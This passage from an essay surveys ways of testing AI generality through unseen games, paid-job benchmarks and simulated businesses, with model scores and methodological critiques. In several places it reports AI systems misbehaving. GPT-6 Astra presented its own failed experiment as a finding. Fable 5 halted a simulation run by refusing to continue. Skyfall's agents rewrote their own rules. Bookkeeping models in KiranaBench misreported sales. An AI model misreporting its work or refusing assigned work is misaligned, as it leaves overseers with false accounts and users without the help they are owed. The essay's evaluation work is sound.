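Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may never explore positions like these. Whatever the cause, a long winning record against ordinary opponents mostly measures average play. A tester who wants to know whether a system understands a game should also pay a few people to look for strange ways to beat it, then see whether it can learn to defend against them.

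### Games the system has not seen

A test can avoid rewarding programs as narrow as Deep Blue by keeping the game secret until the test begins. Stanford University researchers started such a contest, called general game playing, in 2005. The organizers write the rules of each game in a formal logical language and send them to the competing programs shortly before play. The programs must then play without human help. Deep Blue would have scored nothing because it could not have read the rules.

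These contests test something broader than chess, but they give a program complete and exact rules, so it can simulate the game perfectly and search for good moves. CadiaPlayer, which won in 2007 and 2008, did this largely by playing out huge numbers of semi-random games and favoring moves that tended to win. This method works on many games that nobody chose in advance, but it does not help with a film or a tax return. CadiaPlayer was still a narrow system, although its one kind of task was learning whatever board game the organizers had written down.

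### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 withholds the rules as well. ARC Prize set up an in-house studio to make the 135 games and told its developers to make them unlike existing games. The games have no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", so a player needs only basic ideas like objects, shapes and gravity. The studio also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

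A test run goes like this:

1. The model gets a short prompt explaining that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and that it should reply with its next action. The prompt doesn't mention what winning consists of.
2. The model receives the current picture, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors.
3. It chooses one action. Depending on the game, this may be one of five keys, an undo button or a click on a cell.
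4. The game responds with a new picture. Nothing moves while the model thinks, so slow thinking carries no penalty.
5. The model works out from the changes what it controls, what the obstacles do and how to finish the level. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.
6. If the model uses five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, ARC Prize stops the run.

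A level's score is the squared ratio of the human baseline, h, to the number of actions the model took, a. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also sets a cap:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The 1.15 cap limits the credit for beating people, so one lucky shortcut can't make up for poor play elsewhere. Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model finished. The overall score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

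For example, a game with five levels has weights that add up to 15. If a model matches the human baseline on the first three levels, but needs twice as many actions on the fourth and four times as many on the fifth, its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 49%. A test that only measured whether the model finished would have given it 100%. If the model had matched people on the first four levels and failed the last one, it would have scored 10/15, or 67%. A model can therefore score higher by being efficient, even if it finishes fewer levels.

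ARC Prize measured human performance with unusual care. It brought 486 members of the public to a test center in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They got no instructions and one attempt at each game, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Deep Blue's engineers, by contrast, had years to prepare for a game whose rules they knew.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The best model at the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the hidden games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. Scores then rose sharply over about two months. The dates and scores below come from ARC Prize's pages.

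| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on hidden games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Official |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% | Official |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Official |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

The July comparison may not have been fair. According to The Decoder, one point of dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 through an older type of connection that lacked features the connection to Claude already had. If so, part of Opus 5's lead came from the difference in connections.

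The Provider Adapter harness kept Astra's private reasoning between moves. Astra also used this harness when it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. With the Standard harness, Astra had only its visible notes, but those were very good. ARC Prize describes a compact shorthand that Astra invented during play to record the positions of objects, what each control did and the next several steps of a plan.

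ARC Prize also ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and the results suggest that memory mattered much more than effort. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" and never rose above 99.9%. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7%. Oddly, it scored 35.2% there with no reasoning effort, twice its score at low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its working in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

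The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only half right. The adapter supplied no strategy or knowledge of the games, so the model must have solved them. But the 99.9% result depends on a memory system that a person would not have to switch on.

There is also a small risk that some of the hidden games leaked. Astra was scored on 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test models on their makers' servers. ARC Prize acknowledges that some of that material could leak, and keeps another 55 games under tighter control for its competition. A leak seems unlikely to explain much of a jump this large.

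Astra's result is much better evidence of generality than Deep Blue's. Nobody at OpenAI could have written a program for each hidden game, and the model that solved them also does mathematics and office work. The main doubt is how far success at these games carries over to other tasks. Many developers knew the format by September, and even the unfamiliar games had fixed rules, a definite goal and a world that changed only when the player acted.

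ARC Prize and Marcus both judged Astra by standards they had set before its result. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, but it had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof. Marcus called the result "great and impressive" but not proof, and his own list of tasks was nearly two years old. ARC Prize did change one rule, in AI's favor. Its launch paper ruled out harnesses on the official leaderboard, but it now reports scores with the Provider Adapter alongside the Standard ones. ARC Prize also admits that Astra disproved its prediction that efficiency would still separate people from AI after AI could finish the games.

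### Commercial video games

Another approach is to test a system on many games that people already play for fun. Commercial games are richer than ARC-AGI-3's puzzles, with characters, stories and enemies that attack while the player is thinking. They are also harder to use for a fair comparison.

DeepMind ran an early version of this kind of test in 2015, when one of its programs learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. The program matched or beat a professional games tester on many of them. The tester practiced each game for about two hours, while the program played each for about 38 days, more than 400 times as long, and had to learn each game from scratch.

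Language models don't need to learn each game from scratch. VideoGameBench, a 2025 benchmark of ten popular games from the 1990s, gives a model only the screen images and a brief description of the aims and controls. The best model at its release, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the benchmark. In an easier version, where the game pauses while the model thinks, the figure rose to 1.6%, so speed was part of the problem but clearly not most of it. AI GameStore, from early 2026, has 100 short games adapted from popular titles on Apple's App Store and Steam. Seven leading models played them, and even the best scored less than 10% of the human average on most of the games.

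Those results are already out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* by July 2026, and neither set of scores includes a model as strong as Astra. The problems of comparing models with people remain more relevant than the scores.

Play time can mean minutes on the clock, moves made or practice beforehand. ARC-AGI-3 holds people and models to the same number of moves but sets no limit on the model's thinking time. A real-time game holds them to the same clock, which is harder for a model that takes ten seconds to answer. Either choice is acceptable, but anyone reporting "human-level play" in a headline should say which one the tester made.

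Prior exposure is a worse problem, because a language model was probably trained on many online *Pokémon* walkthroughs, which give the route through caves it has never entered. A person who has played other *Pokémon* games has a similar advantage. A fair test would compare the model with people who have also read the walkthroughs or, better, use a game that has none. Adapting the games, as AI GameStore does, helps somewhat.

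The way a game is presented can favor either people or models. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that ARC-AGI-3's human testers saw colored shapes on a screen, while the models received a text version of each picture. A person would find a page of 4,096 color codes almost unreadable, but a model may process it more easily than an image.

The harness can also turn a game into a different task. In Ramp Labs' *We Put Claude Code in RollerCoaster Tycoon*, the coding agent Claude Code runs a theme park from a text terminal. It reads about 100 figures on finances, breakdowns and guests' complaints, and lists the jobs to do within seconds. A human player has to click through windows to find the same figures. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, Astra wrote a maze solver for a maze game. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no such tools, so this result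 reflects both the model and its tools.

### From a theme park to a firm

People are tempted to infer more from success at management games than from success at chess, because management games look like work. A player who builds rides, hires mechanics and sets ticket prices seems to be doing a chief executive's job.

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, seems to have acted on something like this inference. Its founders had sold a research lab, Maluuba, to Microsoft, and a Maluuba team then reached the maximum score on *Ms. Pac-Man* by dividing the game among more than 150 cooperating agents. In July 2026 Skyfall announced that it would buy a small business for up to $1 million and put an AI in charge. Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* reports that the founders say they first tested their AI on *RollerCoaster Tycoon*.

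Skyfall's own published research gives the inference little support. *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025) describes a simulator that Skyfall built along similar lines. The player takes one action each morning, such as placing a ride, hiring a janitor or paying for research, and tries to make the park as valuable as possible. The best language model, GPT-5, reached 8.8% of the human score over 50 days and 4.4% over 100 days, when planning mattered more. Claude and Gemini did nothing on over 40% of their turns in the longer game. Several models paid to develop an expensive roller coaster they then couldn't afford to build.

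The comparison put the models at a disadvantage. The human score came from players on an online leaderboard, who could retry the same park as often as they liked and share strategies. The models got the manual and could see only their last five turns. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues describe the human score as a ceiling, not a like-for-like comparison. The models are also a year old, and the study doesn't include a score for the system that Skyfall later put in charge of businesses.

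One result in the study weakens the inference, however well later models do. The researchers also trained a small program by trial and error on a simplified version of the game, in which fixed rules filled in details such as prices and positions. It scored 7.8% over 50 days, nearly level with GPT-5. If skill at the game showed fitness to run a firm, this program would be almost as fit as GPT-5, even though it can't read an email.

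A theme-park simulator requires some of the abilities a manager needs, including planning ahead and spending limited money when the results are uncertain. But the player has a clear goal and a short list of permitted actions. In a firm, somebody has to notice, without a menu of options to prompt them, that the supplier's contract has changed or that a customer's complaint is really a legal threat.

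Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, describes a small example from Skyfall's first months in business. Two of the company's software agents kept assigning a routine website update to each other, and one of them lacked the access to make the change. The system eventually rewrote its own rules and now has a coordinating agent to settle such disputes. This is an impressive recovery from a problem that the park game could not have prepared it for, because a player in the game never has to work out who has permission to build something.

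By November 2026 Steve-001 was running three small digital businesses that Skyfall had bought. One business's monthly revenue had increased by 127.7%, another's was still about 3% below its level at purchase, and Stanciuc calls the third too new to assess. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, so none of the three is an autonomous firm, meaning a firm where no person makes the operating decisions.

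Skyfall originally aimed to double one company's revenue within six months, according to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026). The best of its three businesses has more than doubled its monthly revenue, but having three businesses gave Skyfall three chances to succeed. Revenue also doesn't show how much the growth cost. Without a similar business still run by its old owner for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the change Steve-001 caused.

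Another objection is that the businesses are too small to test leadership. An opinion piece in UNLEASH (2026) argues that a firm worth under $1 million is manageable because it has no middle managers to garble instructions and no team that quietly ignores a new policy. This seems right about large companies, but generality doesn't require the ability to run one, since most people couldn't either.

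A tester could check this inference directly by having a dozen different AI systems play the same management game, then giving each a similar small shop to run for several months. If the systems that ran the best parks also ran the best shops, a high score in the game would be useful to an investor. Results from one system running three businesses can't show whether success in the game is correlated with success in business.

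## Doing paid jobs

The most direct way to find out whether an AI can do a job is to give it one. Nils Nilsson proposed this in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test and called it the employment test. It has no pass mark. Progress toward human-level AI is a fraction:

progress = jobs that machines can do acceptably / jobs that people do

For the denominator, Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, drew on America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. His sample of 22 includes paralegal, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counselor. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, ranks this test as harder than Wozniak's coffee test and a proposal that a robot enroll at a university and earn a degree. One job on the list, housekeeping cleaner, involves working in a stranger's kitchen, as the coffee test does.

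Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his reply that humans do all of them, so human-level AI should too. No single human does all of them, which slightly weakens his reply. But a paralegal who can't repair a small engine could probably learn to, and that ability to learn matters more to generality than the number of jobs she can already do.

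### One machine or 1,500

Suppose a company builds 1,500 separate programs, one for each job on Nilsson's list. The fraction of jobs that machines can do reaches 100%, but none of the programs is general. The proofreading program, for example, can't do the hotel desk job.

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes a passage in which Nilsson argues for "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than special-purpose systems. The employment test detects generality only if one such general-purpose system does the jobs. If special-purpose systems do them, the test measures how much work engineers have automated, and all the generality may have come from the engineers.

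Adams and colleagues require, among other things, that a general AI take on new tasks without reprogramming. They give the example of Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Moving its technology to a call center would have taken substantial reprogramming, which they compare to brain surgery on a person who needs to take on a new kind of task.

A developer could make the 1,500 programs look like a single system by hiding them behind a switchboard that passes each request to the right one. The tester can expose this by teaching the system a job that isn't on the list, because the switchboard would have no program for it. A separate harness for every job would be a milder form of the same trick, so the tester should allow only the teaching that a new employee would get, such as a manual, a demonstration and some corrections.

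### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

In January 2026, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposed a test that includes teaching the AI. The test, described in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026), gives the AI a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and reveals nothing about it beforehand. For example, the AI might train as a call center operator, then take calls while receiving feedback. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

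Ng intends the secrecy to stop developers from tuning their models to the test. He also thinks a demanding test would reduce the hype around AGI, and he would be pleased if every current system failed it.

The Turing-AGI Test is easier than Nilsson's in one way, since it excludes anything a remote worker couldn't do. But it requires the AI to match a skilled professional, while Nilsson required only acceptable work. It also directly tests whether the AI can learn a job, which Nilsson wanted from a general system but left out of his fraction.

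Ng doesn't specify how many jobs the judge should test the AI on, and a single week in a call center is too small a sample to show much. Suppose a general system could learn 95% of remote jobs and a more limited one could learn 60%. If the judge picks one job at random, the general system is only about 1.6 times as likely to pass as the limited one. If the judge picks five and the AI must pass all of them, the general system has a 77% chance and the limited one an 8% chance, a ratio of about 10. Starting from a 20% probability that the system is general, one pass would raise it to 28% and five would raise it to 71%.

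### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring Nilsson's fraction, at least for work done on a computer. The researchers built the index mainly by buying finished work from freelancers. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and removed those they couldn't test properly. They removed local photography because it requires a body, and search-engine optimization because its results take time to appear.

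The researchers recruited 358 freelancers, who had done an average of 89 jobs on the site, and paid about $41 for each sample of past work. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, although a few had cost over $10,000. They keep 230 of the projects private so developers can't train on them.

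The AI gets the written brief and the input files and has to produce the finished work. Three evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy the items and still fall below professional standards. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, perhaps partly because most of the early failures were obvious. One AI delivered an eight-second video when the brief called for eight minutes. Others drew houses that changed appearance from one view to the next.

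The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Most of the six were cheap, and together they were worth $1,720 out of about $144,000, or 1.2% of the total value.

Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in the summer of 2026, though with a stronger harness than earlier models had used, which may account for some of the gain. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed the new model at 41.3%, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, a difference of about one project. Astra failed about four in five freelance projects despite its near-perfect play in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

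A score of 41.3% is good evidence of breadth, because the projects come from many trades and the developers couldn't see most of them. It may already be higher than any one freelancer could score. A specialist in that kind of work sets the human standard for each project, and an architect asked to mix a soundtrack or animate a logo would usually do badly. Failing 59% of the projects is therefore weak evidence against generality.

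However, an average doesn't show how much a model's performance varies between categories. If the categories were equal in size, a model could score about 40% by completing every project in nine of them and none in the other fourteen. Judging generality from the index therefore requires the score in each category.

Mazeika and colleagues explain why a very high score would suggest general ability. Electronic calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but they couldn't do the new jobs those people retrained for. An AI that could do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to do new jobs too, provided it hadn't merely learned the test. Keeping the test projects hidden only partly prevents that.

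Some human work also went into preparing the briefs. The freelancers who had completed the projects supplied the briefs, and the researchers asked them for clarifications or missing files where necessary. A vague request from a client on Upwork, such as one for "something modern", hasn't been clarified in this way.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, covers a wider range of occupations but sets smaller assignments. Its tasks draw on 44 occupations and are one-shot, so the model can't ask questions or revise its work after submitting it. Mazeika and colleagues summarize its early results as close to human parity on the kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing and web searches. That same month, the best agent failed 97.5% of their own projects. Both results can be right, since a model may be able to write a sound memo but not deliver a finished building design.

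Later GDPval scores are harder to interpret. *GDPval-AA v2*, a version of the test that uses Elo ratings, doesn't directly report how often a model matches a professional. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026) gives Opus 5 a rating of 1861, more than 100 points above Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons with the other model. That helps someone choose between the two, but both could still be worse than a professional. According to TheZvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by November OpenAI was using an internal second version of GDPval in its launch charts for GPT-6.2.

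Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to GDPval's choice of fields because they think AI's effects are too uneven to choose fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Their own benchmark concentrates on fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This makes sense for an investor, but a test of generality should favour the fields it leaves out, because developers have the least reason to train for them.

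Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But they note that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to get closer to a real workplace by testing models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the background information that a new hire would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

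In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, with work that met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Hong and colleagues still count every task as a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back.

Hong (2026) published another round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, on 17 November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

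Fable 5.2's 82% here isn't directly comparable to its 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, because Epoch gives partial credit and the index counts only projects that a client would accept. A model that met 82% of the requirements on every task would score 82% under Epoch's rule but might score zero on the index.

The lack of any passes is also slightly misleading. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task before the October results because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once an AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always make AI look incapable of the job. Testers should keep solved tasks in the total, even if running them again is a waste of money.

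### Why doing the tasks is not doing the job

Freelance projects and office assignments come with instructions, but most jobs also involve deciding what needs doing, and much of the other work happens away from a computer. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer, but acknowledges that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

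Employers also expect people to improve. Epoch's test resembles a new hire's first day, and a company may accept a poor first day if the sixth month is good. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, which suggests that a model could do very badly by this standard. A tester could set similar assignments for eight weeks, give the AI and a human trainee the same corrections, and compare how much each improves. If the AI makes the same mistake in week eight as in week one, it can do some of the tasks, but nobody can train it for the job.

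Working with other people adds another difficulty. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires dealing with a client, such as tutoring, or belonging to a team, such as project management. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI could score 100% and still do worse than people at such work. Working out what somebody wants is especially important when the instructions are poor. TheZvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the user wanted. A simple test is to leave one necessary fact out of the brief, let the AI message a client, and see whether it asks for the missing fact.

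Accountability is partly a legal matter. If the law requires a licensed engineer to approve the plans for a bridge, an AI can't do the whole job, however good its plans are, and the test would give a false negative. But being responsible for work also takes ability. The engineer has to check her own calculations, notice when something looks wrong and warn the client before construction starts.

Current models are unreliable at catching their own mistakes. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their text too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Any researcher might set the limit wrongly, but Astra's failure to recognize the mistake is a better reason not to leave it in charge of the project. Mazeika and colleagues likewise trace many failed freelance projects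 to agents that couldn't check their own work.

Physical work causes a different problem, because a system needs only mental abilities to count as general AI. At least eight of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample are mainly manual, including dishwasher and farm worker, so a system without a body could do at most 14 of them, or 64%, even if its mind were better than any human's. Nilsson's fraction is still a reasonable measure of how much work machines can do, but a tester interested in generality should report the manual jobs separately.

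### Jobs that disappear without a machine doing them

Counting the jobs that have disappeared can't reliably replace testing, because employers often redesign work around a machine. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did.

A job can disappear without any machine learning to do all of it, so its disappearance doesn't show that a machine has general intelligence. Elevator operators lost their jobs this way. An operator drove the car with a lever, lined it up with each floor, opened the doors and told visitors where to find the shoe department. Engineers installed automatic leveling and doors, passengers started pressing the buttons, and a sign by the entrance gave directions to the shoe department.

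Counting lost jobs can therefore produce false positives. It can also produce false negatives when customers or the law keep a person in a job that an AI could do. Economic growth has similar problems as a measure of general AI.

This objection barely weakens the employment test, because Nilsson cared about whether machines could do the jobs, which employment figures don't measure. The tester should give the AI the job as people do it now. If an employer has to simplify the job first, or pay someone to fix the AI's work, the result should count that as part of the human share.

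Redesign makes Nilsson's fraction hard to track over time. Suppose there are 1,000 jobs and machines can do 300 of them. Employers automate those 300, and people move into 300 new jobs that machines can't yet do. The fraction falls from 30% to zero on an updated list, although the machines are as capable as before. It stays at 30% on the original list, but testers are then measuring performance at jobs that no longer exist.

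A tester could keep the original list to measure progress and use the new jobs to test for generality. The system's makers couldn't have built it for jobs that didn't exist yet, and people have to learn those jobs too. If one unchanged system could learn most of the 300 from the same training people get, it would be the kind of educable machine Nilsson had in mind.

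## Running a simulated company

Testing an AI by having it run a real company is slow, because it takes a year to measure a year's profit. Testers also can't give a second AI the same customers and conditions. They therefore often build a simulation, in which a program takes the place of the customers, the suppliers and the bank, so no real customer loses money if the AI ruins the business. A simulated year takes hours or days. Testers can put every model in the same market and repeat each run several times to see how much of the profit was luck.

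The designer has to invent the customers, so a simulated profit shows only that an AI can sell to people who behave as the designer expects.

### A vending machine and $500

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. Andon Labs, which also puts AI in charge of real machines and shops, built the test like this:

1. The AI starts with $500 and instructions to make as much money as possible. The instructions say that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count, so unsold stock is worth nothing.
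2. It searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them to place orders. Its inbox refreshes overnight.
3. Some suppliers try to cheat it, by quoting absurd prices or by promising one deal and delivering another. Honest suppliers bargain hard too. Deliveries arrive late, and a trusted supplier may go out of business.
4. Goods arrive at a storeroom. The AI moves them to the machine and sets the prices.
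5. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The AI has to collect cash from the machine, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time.
6. The machine's location costs $2 a day. If the AI can't pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early.

None of these steps is hard by itself, but keeping track of them over 3,000 to 6,000 messages is, so Andon Labs supplies tools for taking notes and setting reminders. It reports that the best models worked at a steady pace all year and got their stock cheaply by haggling or finding better suppliers.

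In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,181.87 and Claude Opus 4.7 third with $10,936.76. The gap between second and third could easily be due to chance, since Andon Labs reports a margin of more than $2,000 either way for Opus 5's average.

The balance leaves out the cost of running the AI. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) during a run. At an assumed price of $10 per million, that would cost $600 to $1,000, more than the business started with. Astra would still have made a good profit at that price, but a model that turned $500 into $1,200 might not have.

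Whether $15,514.70 is a good result for a year's work depends on what a person would have made. Epoch AI reports an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's average. Epoch AI doesn't explain how Andon Labs calculated this figure, which is an estimate of what a strategy could earn, not a score that a person achieved. A designer who knows which snacks sell and how far each supplier will drop its price can devise a strategy that earns much more than a newcomer would. The estimate suggests that the models have plenty of room to improve, but it would be a poor threshold for human-level management.

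### A software firm with hidden customers

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives the AI a much more complicated business, a fictional company called NovaMind that sells software subscriptions. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers, and the AI runs it for 500 simulated days or until the company's cash falls below zero. The AI sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and customer support, and negotiates with large clients. It has 34 tools and a company database of 19 tables, and can write its own programs to use them.

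The simulator has 26 groups of customers, and each customer has a private budget and private standards. A customer judges a subscription plan by its surplus:

surplus = perceived quality − quality required at that price

Customers choose the plan with the largest surplus among those they can afford, and cancel if every plan has a negative surplus. In an invented example, a customer requires a quality of 50 from a $12 plan and 80 from a $25 plan, and perceives the product's quality as 60. She subscribes at $12, with a surplus of 10, but would refuse to pay $25. Then a competitor improves its product, and her requirement at $12 rises to 65. Her surplus is now −5, so she cancels at her next billing date, although NovaMind's product is as good as before.

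The AI has to infer each customer's budget, standards and satisfaction from cancellations, support requests and complaints on a simulated social network. It also has to spend money long before it earns any back. In Claude Fable 5's best run, the company's cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 and ended at $12.6 million. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to setbacks by cutting costs. It never went bankrupt, but its best run ended with $390,000.

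Some of the models' work was impressive regardless of their final balances. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a simulation of future sign-ups and cancellations and used it to forecast cash under pessimistic and optimistic assumptions. GPT-5.5 searched its records of past negotiations to estimate what large clients would pay.

Fable 5's result has changed between versions of the study. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported that 3 of 14 models had ended their best run with more than $1 million: Fable 5 with $47.15 million, Opus 4.8 with $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 with $21.3 million. Opus 4.8 took over part of the work in two of Fable 5's runs, and the third run stopped when Fable 5 refused to continue. The revised paper of July 2026 gives the same figures for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but puts Fable 5's best run at $12.6 million. Chen and colleagues also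 ran a simple fixed rule that used no AI and made $15.76 million, more than Fable 5's revised figure but less than the best runs of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

These figures come from the best of only three runs, so they are a weak basis for ranking models. GPT-5.5 made its $21.3 million in one run and went bankrupt in the other two.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that a nearly perfect manager could finish with about $2.2 billion. They add up what every customer group could pay, subtract the costs and multiply by 0.49 to allow for delays and lost deals. They call this a rough calculation of the room for improvement, and nobody has demonstrated a strategy that reaches it. This makes it even less suitable as a human standard than Andon Labs' $63,000.

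### Suppliers, rivals and staff

Language models play the suppliers in Vending-Bench 2, which makes the bargaining lively but hard to trust. Chen and colleagues object that these suppliers can reward an AI for promises that no real supplier would believe. For example, an AI that has never bought more than 40 cans might get a discount by promising to order 10,000 next month. A real wholesaler would probably check the AI's past orders and refuse.

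*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the bargaining, but fixed rules rather than a language model determine what price a supplier will accept and when it will give way. A language model only puts those decisions into words, so the AI under test can't get a better price by writing charmingly. Customers follow a fixed demand formula too. The 6,886 products and 576 suppliers come from data on Taobao and Tmall, two Chinese shopping sites, and about a quarter of the suppliers are frauds.

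In E-Commerce Bench, the AI starts with ¥100,000 and can run up to four online stores for a year. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with the highest average balance of 18 models, ¥1,431,425 over five runs, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at bargaining and avoiding fraud, yet ranked near the middle on profit. Strong sales can apparently make up for a lot of bad purchases, so a tester who looks only at the final balance may miss a serious weakness.

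Fan and colleagues also checked whether the models learned from experience, which matters more for generality than profit does. They looked at 8,647 cases in which a model bought the same item again from the same honest supplier. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting better prices as the year went on. The harness deleted old messages when the record grew too long, which probably made learning harder. But each model could also keep 20 notes, and one would be enough to record what a supplier had accepted last time. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which improved the most, comes from the same team at Alibaba that built the test.

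Real businesses also have competitors. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, several AIs run vending machines at the same location, which leads to price wars. The AIs may trade or cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Each score depends on the opponents, so the final balance alone doesn't show whether an AI ran its business well or had weak rivals.

In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two. They put eight AI-run companies in one market for 500 days, each with $500,000 in cash. Customers choose among all the companies' products or buy nothing. Because the market is simulated, the researchers can run it again from the same starting conditions, with a fixed rule replacing the AI at one company. The difference between the two runs shows what that AI gained for itself and how it affected the other seven companies.

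GPT-5.6 Sol earned about $132,000 more than the rule did in the same position, while its seven rivals together did about $221,000 worse. GPT-6 Astra earned about $116,000 more than the rule, but its rivals did about $350,000 better. Yan and colleagues suspect that Sol took more of its rivals' customers, while Astra's rivals saved more by cutting their spending than they lost in sales. Both models' profits may also be partly due to weak competitors, since five of the eight models lost money on average.

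*KiranaBench* (Churiwal, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI's own account of its business can be trusted. It simulates a *kirana*, a small Indian general store, for 30 days. The same model plays the manager, cashier, helper and bookkeeper. The manager can look up the shop's cash, stock and net worth, but can learn what the staff did only by asking them. Ordinary code calculates the profit, so the model can't inflate it, and daily audits compare the staff's reports with what happened.

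Two of the four models tested, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, reported the day's sales correctly every time. The smaller gpt-oss-20b got them wrong on 6% of days, and LFM2.5-8B-A1B on 27%. In one case, gpt-oss's helper reported a payment of 10,000 rupees that nobody in the shop could have made. A tester who relied on these models' bookkeeping might have recorded profits that didn't exist.

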